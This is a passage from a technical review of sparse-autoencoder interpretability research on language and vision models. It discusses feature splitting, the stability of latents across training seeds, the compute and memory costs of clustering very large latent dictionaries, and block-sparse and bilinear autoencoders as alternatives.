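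They first added each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE, one at a time, to the 768-latent SAE and measured the change in reconstruction error. The error should fall if the latent adds new information and rise if it repeats something the smaller SAE already represents, because the reconstruction then includes the same thing twice.

Whether a latent raised or lowered the error depended on how similar it was to its closest match in the small SAE. Of the 657 latents whose closest match had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or less, 628 lowered the error. One of them fires on "make sure", and its closest match, with a similarity of 0.35, is a latent for words like "suggest". Of the other 879 latents, 598 raised the error. Bussmann and Leask call the first group novel latents and the second group reconstruction latents. They put the novel share at about 35%, although it is 43% for this pair of SAEs. The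 cutoff is rough, since nearly a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) extended this work to two Gemma Scope SAEs, lowering the cutoff to 0.4. They also swapped latents in groups by linking every latent in the small SAE to each similar latent in the large one, then replacing the small SAE's latents in each connected component with the large SAE's. On average, these swaps lowered both the error and the number of active latents.

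Some latents in the large SAEs had several parents in the small one, so they were combinations of features rather than finer pieces of one. Suppose a small SAE has three latents for colours and three for shapes, and uses two of them to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one latent, so the sparsity penalty favours it even if colour and shape are unrelated. Leask and colleagues found such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. It broke down a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

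Peng and colleagues dispute that splitting is permanent. They theorize that text representations consist of fixed one-dimensional features and that larger SAEs recover more of them, from the most common to the rarest. A broad latent lost to splitting should therefore come back in a large enough SAE. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models and found examples of this. The SAEs got worse at detecting words beginning with "a" as they grew, then improved at the largest sizes.

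The dip disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the same active count as the largest ones. This suggests that setting the active count too low causes much of the splitting, and that dictionary size matters less. The theory excludes irreducible features with two or more dimensions, but recovering many single directions doesn't rule out that others belong to manifolds.

### What splitting does to clusters

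An SAE can be too small for clustering to find a multidimensional feature, as the weekdays show. In a comment on their post, Bussmann and Leask report that the 768-latent SAE has one weekday latent, while the 49,152-latent SAE has latents for individual days and others that fire on several days. The single latent's decoder vector is close to the average of the decoder vectors for the individual days. Averaging cancels out the days' positions around the circle, so this latent can signal that a word is a weekday but not which one, and no clustering method could recover the circle from it.

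A larger SAE provides enough latents to form a cluster, but it can also split them so finely that the cluster breaks up. If a weekday latent splits into three near-copies, the nearest-neighbour method may cut the ring of weekdays at that point, as it can whenever latents tile a circle unevenly.

If the broad latent returns alongside the specific ones, it could keep the ring in one cluster. If the days form the cone described earlier, with s = 0.5, and the broad latent points in their shared direction, its cosine similarity with every day is 0.71. At any threshold up to 0.71, it links all the days, even where the ring has gaps.

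Combinations create the opposite problem, because they give latents new neighbours. In the colour and shape example, the small SAE's six latents could all be perpendicular, and a search would correctly leave them separate. In the larger SAE, "blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with "blue circle" and "red square". At any threshold up to 0.5, all nine combinations form one cluster that spans five dimensions. The combinations are also mutually exclusive, so a search by Ising couplings could group them too. The irreducibility test should reject this cluster, because colour and shape vary independently.

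Splitting also makes co-activation rarer. In the GPT-2 SAEs, the number of latents active per token rises only from 35 to 44 while the dictionary grows 128-fold, so the average latent fires on 4.6% of tokens in the smallest SAE and 0.045% in the largest. Two unrelated latents with average rates would fire together about 2,100 times in a million tokens in the smallest SAE and 0.2 times in the largest. Estimating chance levels equally well in the largest SAE would take about 10,000 times as much text.

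A split can also affect the two kinds of search in opposite ways. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) models the simplest case, in which several latents keep the original latent's decoder vector but each fires on a different subset of its inputs. Their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 1, but the latents never fire together, so a search by direction would group them and a search for co-activation would separate them.

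They also prove that the angle between two latents' directions doesn't constrain how often the latents fire together, or vice versa, even if the SAE reconstructs every activation exactly. Two latents can point in the same direction and never fire together, or be perpendicular and always fire together. Searches based on direction and searches based on firing together can therefore disagree after a split without either being wrong.

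Peng and colleagues suggest that groups of similar decoder vectors arise because undersized SAEs mix features together. In their 2,048-latent SAE, for example, the latents for words starting with "ab" and "ap" both include part of the general direction for "a". If this explanation is right, such groups should dissolve as the dictionary grows. Under fine tiling, they should become denser instead. If features vary in intensity, the groups should settle at about two latents per dimension. Counting the latents in the weekday plane at each of the eight GPT-2 SAE sizes would test these predictions directly.

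### Retraining with a different seed or design

Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, learn different latents if they start from different random seeds. The usual test pairs up the decoder vectors of the two SAEs and counts a pair as a match if its cosine similarity exceeds 0.7. According to *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Paulo and Belrose found matches for only about 30% of latents in large SAEs. For an SAE with 15 latents, retrained five times, the same test matched 93.3% of latents.

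Stability figures vary between studies, partly because some studies change only the starting weights between training runs, while others also change the order of the training data. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out a direct conflict over whether TopK SAEs are more or less stable than SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty. Different numbers of dead latents may explain part of the conflict.

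The largest test is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time, and measured how often each latent of one SAE had a match in the others. The average was about 75%, but few latents were near it, since many had a match in almost every SAE and a smaller group had one in almost none.

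The unstable latents tend to fire on word fragments, punctuation or capital letters. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The stable group includes latents for single words, so it probably includes latents for weekdays. Researchers could use a second SAE to identify the unstable latents and drop them before clustering.

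Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that instability across training runs often arises when several latents share a subspace, because each run can learn different directions that span it equally well. They reproduced this with artificial data, where SAEs with different seeds recovered the same subspace but not the same latents.

A flat circle tiled by four evenly spaced latents would count as stable by this measure, because no direction in the plane is more than 45 degrees from the nearest latent. The cosine of 45 degrees is 0.71, so all four latents have a match however much the second SAE rotates them. In three dimensions, with six latents along the positive and negative axes, the cosine of the best match can fall to 0.58. The free choice of axes can therefore explain unstable latents in features with three or more dimensions, but not in a flat circle with at least four evenly spaced latents.

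Bhalla and colleagues used optimal transport to compare SAEs of different designs trained on the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B. This method pairs the latents of two SAEs so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, and it can divide one latent's weight among several partners. The decoder directions agreed only weakly, the latents' activations on random text agreed slightly better, and their activations on sentences from a single manifold agreed strongly. The researchers conclude that different SAEs preserve the same geometry even though they divide it up differently.

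Some of that agreement is unavoidable. If only the temperature changes between sentences, the strengths in every SAE depend only on the temperature, and any SAE that reconstructs the activations well has to preserve their arrangement. The comparison is still useful because it shows that SAEs can represent a manifold similarly even when their decoder vectors match poorly.

### Are clusters steadier than latents?

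These results give a reason to expect clusters to vary less between SAEs than individual latents do. If two SAEs cover the same circle with latents at different angles, the latents differ but span the same plane. A search that recovers enough of the latents in each SAE should then find the same candidate feature in both.

This applies only to a cluster's subspace, not to its exact list of latents, which is less stable than any single latent. If each of eight latents had an independent 75% chance of reappearing, all eight would reappear only 10% of the time. Clustering adds more instability, since one extra latent can merge two features into one cluster and two missing latents can split a ring into separate clusters.

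None of these studies tested whether clusters are steadier. Gerasimov and colleagues came closest when they compared the subspace spanned by all the unstable latents in one SAE with the corresponding subspace in another, and found that the two subspaces largely agree. They also trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors, and it worked almost as well on other SAEs as on the one it was trained on.

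But that subspace combines every unstable latent, and its effective dimension is roughly 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A random vector would have around 60% of its squared length inside a subspace that large, so agreement at this scale doesn't show that a particular plane would reappear. Bhalla and colleagues compared individual manifolds, but they used labelled sentences to find them and didn't repeat their unsupervised search on a second SAE.

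Researchers found the weekday cluster in several layers of GPT-2 and in Mistral using different searches, which is encouraging. But they already knew what a weekday cluster looks like, and the less familiar candidates have not been found repeatedly in this way.

A direct test would be to run the same search on several SAEs that differ only in their random seed and compare the clusters' subspaces. The comparison could use the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, which is 1 for identical planes and about 0.003 for random planes in GPT-2. Shuffled clusters of the same sizes would serve as a control.

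Suvorikova and colleagues offer another way to score the match. Their version of optimal transport weights each latent by its average squared strength and measures what fraction of one group's weight goes to a chosen group in the other SAE. It also gives confidence intervals, provided researchers choose the groups before looking at the evaluation text. They compared SAEs with different seeds in four language models but haven't applied the measure to candidate features from a cluster search.

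## What does a search over millions of latents cost?

The largest SAE with a published size seems to be the one Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which has 33,554,432 latents and covers the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI has trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses one with 2.1 million on GPT-4o. Some large numbers are totals over many SAEs. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs for many layers of three Qwen3 models and report dictionary sizes of about 16,000 and 65,000.

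Large dictionaries also contain many dead latents, which Templeton and colleagues defined as those that stayed off throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. They found that 2% of latents were dead in an SAE with 1 million, 35% in one with 4 million and 65% in the largest, which leaves the largest with about 11.7 million live latents. Dropping its dead latents before a search cuts the number of pairs by a factor of eight. It also loses some rare latents, because one that fires on one token in 100 million has a 90% chance of staying off in a sample of that size.

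None of the searches described so far covered more than about 65,000 latents. The largest dictionary has 512 times as many latents and about 260,000 times as many pairs, so its computing requirements are estimates based on array sizes. The estimates assume activations of width d = 4,096, as in Mistral 7B, and a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, which current data-centre GPUs can do.

### Memory runs out before computing time

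A full matrix of cosine similarities has N² entries. At 4 bytes each it takes 4N² bytes, and computing it takes about 2N²d operations:

| Latents | Full matrix | Operations | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,576 | 2.4 GB | 5 × 10¹² | 0.05 seconds |
| 65,536 | 17 GB | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 0.4 seconds |
| 1 million | 4.4 TB | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 90 seconds |
| 16 million | 1.1 PB | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 6 hours |
| 34 million | 4.5 PB | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 26 hours |

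Comparing every pair of latents takes only a minute or two even with a million latents, but the results don't fit in an ordinary machine's memory. Storing each pair once instead of twice halves the memory needed, but the results still don't fit.

Engels and colleagues found it "difficult" to run spectral clustering on the 65,536 latents of the Mistral SAE, but they don't say why. Memory is a likely reason, since each of their jobs had 64 GB. Numerical software often uses 8-byte numbers, which would double the size of the similarity matrix to 34 GB. The matrix and its Laplacian would then take 69 GB together. The same two matrices would take less than 10 GB for the GPT-2 SAE, which they did cluster this way.

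Sparse eigensolvers remove part of this problem. They find the leading eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by vectors, so they need only the edges that exist. If each of a million latents has 50 neighbours, one multiplication takes about 10⁸ operations, compared with 2 × 10¹² for the full matrix.

However, spectral clustering needs one eigenvector per cluster, and the eigenvectors aren't sparse. At about 25 latents per cluster, as in the GPT-2 search, a million latents need 42,000 eigenvectors, which take up 176 GB. For the largest dictionary, the eigenvectors take up 180 TB. At this cluster size, they use a twenty-fifth as much memory as the full matrix, so their memory also grows with the square of N. Eigensolvers converge slowly when eigenvalues lie close together, and a graph with 42,000 nearly separate groups has about 42,000 eigenvalues near zero.

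One compromise is to split the graph into connected components first, then run spectral clustering only inside components that look too large. The matrix for a component of 1,000 latents, the largest size in the Mistral search, takes 4 MB. Spectral clustering can't rejoin latents that the first step separated, so the first threshold should be low enough to leave some components too big.

K-subspace clustering avoids the pairwise matrix because it compares latents with subspaces instead of with each other. But Levinson chose the starting points with a column-pivoted QR decomposition, which doesn't scale in the same way. It repeatedly picks the decoder vector with the largest component outside the span of the earlier picks, and after d picks they span the whole space. It can therefore supply at most 4,096 starting directions when d is 4,096, but a million latents would need about 49,000 clusters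 to keep the cluster size of Levinson's finer run, which was about 21 latents.

### Nearest neighbours without the full matrix

The nearest-neighbour method that Engels and colleagues used instead produces a very small graph. With two links per latent, even the largest dictionary needs only about 0.5 GB for the links and their weights. A program can build this graph without ever storing the full matrix:

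1. Take a block of 1,000 latents.
2. Compute their cosine similarities with every latent in the dictionary. For a million latents, this takes about 4 GB.
3. Keep the k nearest neighbours of each latent in the block, and discard the rest.
4. Repeat with the next block.

The result is exact. The same procedure works for the plain threshold method if step 3 keeps every edge above τ. The number of operations still grows with the square of N, but 26 hours on one GPU for the largest published dictionary is affordable. Its decoder would take 550 GB at the assumed width, so the program would have to read it in pieces. (Anthropic hasn't published the actual width.)

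An approximate index is faster because it compares each latent with only a small part of the dictionary. A common one, HNSW, links every vector to some of its near neighbours in a graph with several layers, from a top layer with few vectors to a bottom layer with all of them. A search starts in the top layer and repeatedly moves to the linked vector closest to the target. When no linked vector is closer than the current one, the search continues from there in the layer below.

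*Manifold-Preserving Superpixel Hierarchies and Embeddings for the Exploration of High-Dimensional Images* (2026) uses HNSW because exact neighbour graphs take a lot of computation on large images, and describes the loss of quality as small to negligible. Dictionaries of latents are not especially large by the standards of nearest-neighbour search. *PiPNN* (2026), a paper on building nearest-neighbour indexes, cites one system that searches a billion points on a single machine and another that clusters graphs with a trillion edges.

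Missed neighbours may matter more for clustering latents than for drawing maps of images. A map barely changes if a few neighbours are missing, but a connected component can split if a single edge is missing. Suppose an index finds each true neighbour 95% of the time, independently. An evenly spaced ring of seven weekday latents has only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of splitting, because the search can find each edge from either end and the ring splits only if at least two edges are missing. A chain is much more fragile if its edges run one way, meaning that each latent has the next among its nearest neighbours but not the reverse. A chain of 20 latents with 19 such edges stays whole only 38% of the time.

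Researchers can measure how many neighbours the index misses by comparing its results with the exact neighbours of 1,000 randomly chosen latents. This check takes less than a second for a dictionary of a million latents. An exact search of the whole dictionary takes about 90 seconds at that size, so there is little reason to use an index. An index makes more sense for tens of millions of latents, or for a search that someone wants to repeat on many SAEs.

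Community detection also scales well if the graph stays sparse. The 2026 study of a biomedical citation graph ran Leiden on 7.4 million nodes. Whether the graph stays sparse depends on the rule for keeping edges. Keeping the top 1% of pairs, as in the clustering of preference data, gives 21 million edges for 65,000 latents and 5.5 billion edges for a million latents. Keeping 50 neighbours per latent gives at most 52 million edges for a million latents.

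### Counting which latents fire together

A score based on firing requires counts of how often pairs of latents fire together, but the program can skip pairs that never do. If 64 latents are active on a token, only 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs fire together there. The Llama SAE with 32,768 latents and the GPT-4o SAE with 2.1 million both have 64 active latents per token, so the number of pairs is the same for both. In sparse counting, the program adds one to the count of every pair of active latents on each token, and it creates an entry for a pair only when the pair first occurs.

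Over 500 million tokens, this takes about 10¹² updates. SAEs with more active latents per token need more updates. Templeton and colleagues report an average of fewer than 300 active latents per token, and 300 latents form 44,850 pairs, about 22 times as many as 64 latents form.

Memory can still be a problem, because a large share of those 10¹² updates may create a new entry for a pair that never occurs again. A full table of pair counts for 2.1 million latents would take 8.8 TB. One solution is to save the active latents for every token, which takes 128 GB for 500 million tokens, and make several passes over the saved data. Each pass counts the pairs for one part of the dictionary and keeps only those that occur often enough to be useful.

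Finding which latents are active takes far more computation than counting them. The encoder performs about 2Nd operations per token. For 500 million tokens, the assumed GPU would take 24 hours with 2.1 million latents and 16 days with 34 million. The language model must also process the text. Engels and colleagues report that saving Mistral's activations on a billion tokens took about 60 hours on one V100, an older GPU, and training the SAEs on them took another 36 hours.

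### Why rare latents need more text

The amount of text is a bigger difficulty than the number of pairs. In an SAE with N latents, of which L0 are active at a time, the average latent fires on a share L0/N of tokens. Two unrelated average latents therefore fire together by chance about once in

(N / L0)²

tokens. This is once in 262,000 tokens for the Llama SAE and once in about a billion for the GPT-4o SAE. Doubling the dictionary with the same active count quadruples the text needed.

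Firing rates are much easier to estimate for single latents than for pairs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) measured single-latent rates over 100 million tokens. In that much text, an average latent of the GPT-4o SAE would fire about 3,000 times, but two unrelated latents would fire together only 0.09 times on average.

How much this matters depends on what the search is looking for. Two average latents in the GPT-4o SAE that fire together half the time would do so about 15 times in a million tokens, which is already well above chance. Detecting that two latents exclude each other takes far more text, because the search must show that they fire together less often than chance predicts, and it would take about 10 billion tokens to expect even ten chance coincidences. A search for latents that fire together is therefore feasible in a very large dictionary, but a search for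 a shattered manifold may need more text than the SAE was trained on. Less text is needed if the latents share a setting, such as dates.

Dropping rare latents is an easy way to shrink the search, but it can remove the features the search is meant to find. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues reduced a GPT-2 SAE from 24,576 latents to 2,048, keeping only latents with a firing rate between 0.1% and 98%, which cut the number of pairs by a factor of 144. The same lower limit would exclude almost all of a larger dictionary. If 64 latents are active per token, the firing rates of all latents add up to 64, so at most 64,000 latents can fire on 0.1% of tokens or more. In the GPT-4o SAE, 64,000 latents are 3% of the dictionary.

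### Fitting Ising couplings

An Ising model has one coupling for every pair of latents, including pairs that never fire together. The 32,768 latents of the Llama SAE need about 537 million couplings, which take up 2.1 GB. Bhalla and colleagues fitted them with L-BFGS, an optimiser that stores its recent steps and gradients. Storing ten of each, which is typical, would add 43 GB.

The computation is manageable because a latent's predicted state can be computed from only a constant and its couplings to the latents that are on. With 64 active latents, each token requires adding about 2 million couplings for the predictions and another 2 million for the gradient. One optimisation step over a million tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10¹² additions. The full fit needs many such steps, repeated for each penalty strength the researchers compare.

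Bhalla and colleagues don't report enough to work out how much compute the Llama search took. They describe the SAE, the optimiser, the rule for choosing the penalty and the clustering that follows, but give no running time, hardware or number of tokens for the fit. They also don't say whether the fit included all 32,768 latents or a filtered set. The 500 million tokens mentioned in their paper are the SAEs' training data, and the filter it describes, which drops latents firing on fewer than 10% of a manifold's points, is part of a measurement on the synthetic benchmark. In a later article, Goodfire says the regrouping takes "extra compute" but gives no figure.

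A full fit becomes impractical at larger sizes. A million latents have 5.5 × 10¹¹ couplings, which take 2.2 TB before the optimiser stores anything else. Researchers could first screen the pairs using counts that take little compute. If this left 100 plausible partners for each of a million latents, the model would have at most about 100 million couplings, fewer than in the Llama search. Researchers could also drop the requirement that J_ij equals J_ji during fitting and run a separate logistic regression for each latent, spreading the regressions across many machines.

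Screening can discard pairs that matter. The partners kept for each latent must include latents that track the topic, even if their raw scores are unremarkable. A screen that keeps only pairs with high co-activation would also discard the exclusions between latents that make the Ising model useful for shattered manifolds.

The text requirement is harder to avoid. The threshold for keeping a coupling rises with the size of the dictionary and the amount of text. In the 512-latent example with a million samples, a coupling had to raise a latent's log-likelihood by about 10. With 2.1 million latents and 20 billion tokens, the same formula requires about 19. An exclusion between two latents can meet that threshold only if they would be expected to fire together roughly 19 times by chance, which takes about 20 billion tokens for two average latents. Running the encoder on that much text would take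 the assumed GPU 40 days. OpenAI trained its 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens, so a large company could do this, but few academic groups could.

### Plotting and inspecting the clusters

Turning clusters into plots took more machine time than any other step for which Engels and colleagues give a figure. They report that each GPT-2 plot took less than 10 minutes and each Mistral plot less than 20, on CPUs. The 500 GPT-2 plots therefore took at most 83 job-hours, and the roughly 2,000 Mistral plots at most 670. The Mistral search produced two clear finds, an average of up to 330 job-hours per find, plus the time someone spent looking at about 1,000 plots for each.

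If the number of clusters grows in proportion to the dictionary, the 2,700 clusters in Mistral become about 43,000 for a million latents and 1.4 million for the largest SAE. The exact neighbour search for a million latents takes 90 seconds, but plotting their clusters at 20 minutes each would take up to 14,400 job-hours. For the largest SAE, the plots would take up to 460,000 job-hours, or 53 years for a single job.

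Much of this machine time is avoidable. The pseudocode from Engels and colleagues reruns the encoder on all the activations for every cluster, but one pass could serve all the clusters. A token with 64 active latents belongs to at most 64 clusters, so the program could encode it once and add a point to the point cloud of each of those clusters. If it kept 10,000 points per cluster, as coordinates in the span of about 25 latents, it would need 1 MB per cluster, or 43 GB for all 43,000.

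Looking at the plots is harder to speed up. At 30 seconds per cluster, a person would need 17 hours for 2,000 clusters, 360 hours for 43,000, and almost six years of full-time work for 1.4 million. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) argues that the main bottleneck has moved from learning features to discovering them. The paper discusses single latents, but the same is true of clusters.

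Many of the latents a person would inspect are also unimportant. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of latent activations to interpret, and that many latents concern syntax or particular tokens.

### Letting a program choose what to inspect

The separability and mixture indices can rank clusters before anyone looks at them. Each measurement of the mixture index takes 10,000 steps of gradient descent, which Engels and colleagues report takes about a minute on toy data. At that rate, measuring four planes per cluster for 43,000 clusters would take about 2,900 job-hours. A simpler method should work in two dimensions. The program could try 1,000 angles and slide a band across the sorted points at each one.

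Ranking helps only if the interesting clusters come near the top. To reach all three of GPT-2's known circles, someone would have to look at about 1,200 of 43,000 clusters, or ten hours' work. With the alternative ranking, they would have to look at about 4,500. Both cutoffs are based on features that people already recognised, and an unfamiliar feature might rank lower.

False positives also become a serious problem at this scale. Suppose one cluster in 1,000 is a real feature, as in Mistral, and a test wrongly passes 1% of the others. Among 43,000 clusters, about 430 false positives would then pass alongside 43 real features. A threshold that looks strict for 1,000 clusters may be far too loose for a larger search, so comparing against shuffled clusters becomes more important as the dictionary grows.

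Some filters need no text. Computing the ratio of latents to dimensions that Dalili and Mahdavi used takes a fraction of a second per cluster. A search could use it to skip clusters without redundancy, but it would miss any feature that an SAE captures compactly. Levinson kept only clusters with an estimated rank of at least 3. This threshold suits a search for triangles but would discard a flat circle.

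Language models can do some of the reading. Marcílio-Jr and Eler gave GPT5-mini the 16 contexts that most strongly activated each of 36,864 latents in an SAE for SmolLM2, a small language model, and asked it to describe each latent briefly. They converted the descriptions into vectors with a text-embedding model and arranged them in a map with several levels of detail. A user can start from broad groups and zoom in on, say, latents for dashes and list markers.

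At about 700 tokens per latent, describing a million latents this way would take around 700 million tokens. Describing 43,000 clusters instead would take 24 times fewer requests. The map groups latents by their descriptions, so it might separate latents for one manifold if their descriptions seem unrelated. None of the searches described here has used a language model to judge the shapes of clusters at scale. A model given both the plot and the text behind each point could at least check whether the order of the points makes sense. Researchers could measure its error rate by mixing in shuffled clusters.

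The remaining candidates still need a causal test. This takes little computing time. Engels and colleagues say their experiments take less than a day to reproduce on two V100 GPUs. But before testing an unfamiliar cluster, someone has to work out what the model might use it for.

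## What are the alternatives to clustering latents after training?

Clustering can only regroup what an SAE has already separated. Bhalla and colleagues argue that in dilution, where many overlapping latents share a manifold, the groups are blurred before clustering begins. A latent that responds to two features fires alongside the latents of both, and no threshold can change that. They call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution", but also the best tool available until someone builds a method whose basic units are shapes instead of directions. Goodfire has said it is developing such architectures.

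Clustering latents after training has practical advantages. It works on any existing SAE, and trying a new threshold takes minutes. It also doesn't require a fixed group size, so one search can return clusters of very different sizes. The alternatives require a new training run, and most of them also require choosing beforehand how many dimensions a feature may have.

### Autoencoders with built-in blocks

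The most direct alternative arranges the latents in blocks of equal size, b, and applies sparsity to whole blocks. On each activation, the autoencoder does the following:

1. It computes a value for every latent, which can be negative because there is no ReLU.
2. It computes each block's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values.
3. It keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets all the others to zero.
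4. It adds up the decoder vectors of the remaining blocks, weighted by their values.

Suppose a block has two latents, with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the weekday plane. A point at 0 degrees on the circle gives the values 1 and 0, and a point at 120 degrees gives -0.5 and 0.87. The norm of the two values is 1 everywhere on the circle, so the block is on for the whole circle, and the values give the position. Rotating both decoder vectors by the same angle changes the values but not the norm. An ordinary SAE adds latents at angles in between, but here that would not help. With a ReLU, the values could not be negative, so the same two latents would reach only a quarter of the plane.

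### Subspace-aware SAEs

Dalili and Mahdavi applied this idea to language models in June 2026. Their subspace-aware SAE adds a penalty on the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix each block uses to turn an activation into the block's contribution. The penalty shrinks directions that a block hardly uses, so a block of size six should be able to hold a two-dimensional feature without using the other four dimensions.

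They prove that this works in a simple setting. If the activations contain only one feature, spread evenly over a sphere, only one block may fire, and the penalty is small enough, then every optimal solution sends almost all inputs to a single block that spans exactly the feature's subspace. The proof doesn't cover activations that contain several features, where the encoder also has to pick the right blocks.

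On synthetic data with several features, the penalty only partly worked. It lowered the effective dimension of blocks matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, while blocks for eight-dimensional features stayed at 7.9. A block that still uses about four dimensions for a one-dimensional feature could also represent other features.

The main comparison used layer 7 of GPT-2 small. The subspace-aware SAE had 4,096 blocks of six latents, with 20 blocks active on each token. Three kinds of ordinary SAE had the same number of latents, 24,576, with a target of 120 active per token. All the SAEs were trained on the same 300 million tokens.

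| Measure | Subspace-aware SAE | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption, word families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Predicting the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Language-model performance kept | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Automatic explanation score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Absorption occurs when the main latents for a feature are weak or off because other latents represent it instead. For example, a latent for words starting with "l" might stay off on "lion" because a lion latent already represents the first letter. The score for word families somewhat favours blocks, since it compares a block of six latents with single latents. It also depends heavily on block size. With blocks of two, mean family absorption rose to 43.4%, close to that of the best ordinary SAE.

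The member-prediction test is fairer and more relevant to multidimensional features. As in the earlier test on word families, a classifier predicts which member the text names, but here it can use only one block or up to six ordinary latents. The ordinary SAEs may still have contained the information, since a TopK SAE with half as many latents reached 84% in the earlier test, where the classifier could use up to 24 latents. Blocks mainly put the information in one place, which clustering also tries to do.

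However, the subspace-aware SAE reconstructs activations less accurately than the best ordinary SAE. The language model loses 1.3% of its performance when it runs on the subspace-aware SAE's output, compared with 0.3% for the ordinary one. The blocks are also harder to describe in a sentence, perhaps because each one combines several related values.

One six-dimensional block in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the block's space. In another GPT-2 SAE, clustering put days, months and years in three separate clusters. Six dimensions are enough for three circles, each in its own plane, so this block may well be several features that training packed together. A block is therefore only a candidate feature, and it needs the same irreducibility tests as a cluster.

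In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi used 4,096 blocks of eight. Eight blocks respond to the names of months, and two of them supply 67% of the total response, whereas the 12 strongest latents of the ordinary SAE supply 28%. In the strongest block, the average positions of the twelve months form a complete ring in calendar order. This is a clear improvement on the ordinary SAE, although the feature still isn't all in one block.

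They also tested the blocks' causal effects, using prompts that lead up to a month or a weekday. Removing the part of the activation that lies in the month block's subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. Adding a vector from that subspace to the activations on other prompts raised this probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, while vectors from the weekday block or random vectors raised it to at most 8.3%. The weekday results were similar. Because the results are totals over all the month names, they show that the block affects whether the model names a month, but they don't show whether position on the ring determines which month it names.

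### Block-sparse featurizers for vision models

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) presents three versions of almost the same architecture for vision models, called a block-sparse featurizer (BSF). The plain version follows the four steps above. The Grassmannian version keeps the decoder vectors in each block perpendicular to each other and reuses them as the encoder. The group-lasso version replaces the fixed number of active blocks with a threshold that shrinks every block's norm and turns off the weakest blocks.

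In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun tested all three on sums of known manifolds, scoring how much of each manifold's variance its best-matching block explained. The BSFs scored between 0.93 and 0.97, out of a possible 0.99. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53, even when it was scored on its best latents, using as many as a block contains.

This result is less decisive than it looks because the researchers generated the data from the model that BSFs assume, and because an SAE that spreads a manifold over many latents will score badly when it is allowed to use only a few. A fairer comparison would first group the SAE's latents, then score each group as a unit.

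Real activations have no known answer to compare with, so Fel and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to describe an activation. The description lists which units are on, gives their values, corrects the remaining error, and includes a share of the dictionary. Blocks save the most bits on the list of active units. For an SAE with 32,768 latents, 64 of them active, the list takes about 664 bits. Grouping the same latents into 8,192 blocks of four, with 16 blocks active, reduces it to about 164 bits, and the number of values to give is still 64.

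On DINOv3, a vision model, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and active count tested. The best block size was between two and four dimensions. Blocks with up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average, judging by their stable rank (the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction).

Stable rank can understate how many dimensions a feature needs. In the vision model InceptionV1, individual neurons and SAE latents each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles, while a single BSF block stays active at every angle. As a curve makes one full turn, the block's output goes around a loop once in one plane, twice in another, and three times in a third. These planes hold 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, respectively. The strongest direction holds at least half of that 59%, so the stable rank is at most about 3.4, even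 though the three planes span six dimensions.

This block also explained the old observation that some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees. They would do so if they read from the plane with two loops. Clustering the SAE's latents might have recovered the circle of angles, but this finer structure is easier to see when one unit covers the whole feature.

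Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be a poor fit if applied directly to language or video, where features may be hierarchical or extend over time. The GPT-2 and Mistral results show that blocks can work on text, but not that they are the best choice. Later work has stayed close to vision. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applied BSFs to models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, and *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) used objects in images to guide what the blocks learn.

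### Bilinear autoencoders

A different approach changes what a single latent can respond to. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, gave each latent two learned vectors, l and r, and multiplied their dot products with the activation:

f(x) = (l · x)(r · x)

This is a quadratic function of the activation. Suppose one latent has l = r = (1, 0) and another has l = r = (0, 1). Their values are x₁² and x₂², which add up to the squared distance from the origin. Their sum is 1 everywhere on the unit circle, so it detects the whole circle.

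Any weighted sum of such latents is also a quadratic function, so a single matrix describes it. The eigenvectors of that matrix with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value are the directions that most affect the sum. Researchers can therefore find the subspace of a combination from the weights alone. A drawback is that every latent gives the same value for an activation and its negative.

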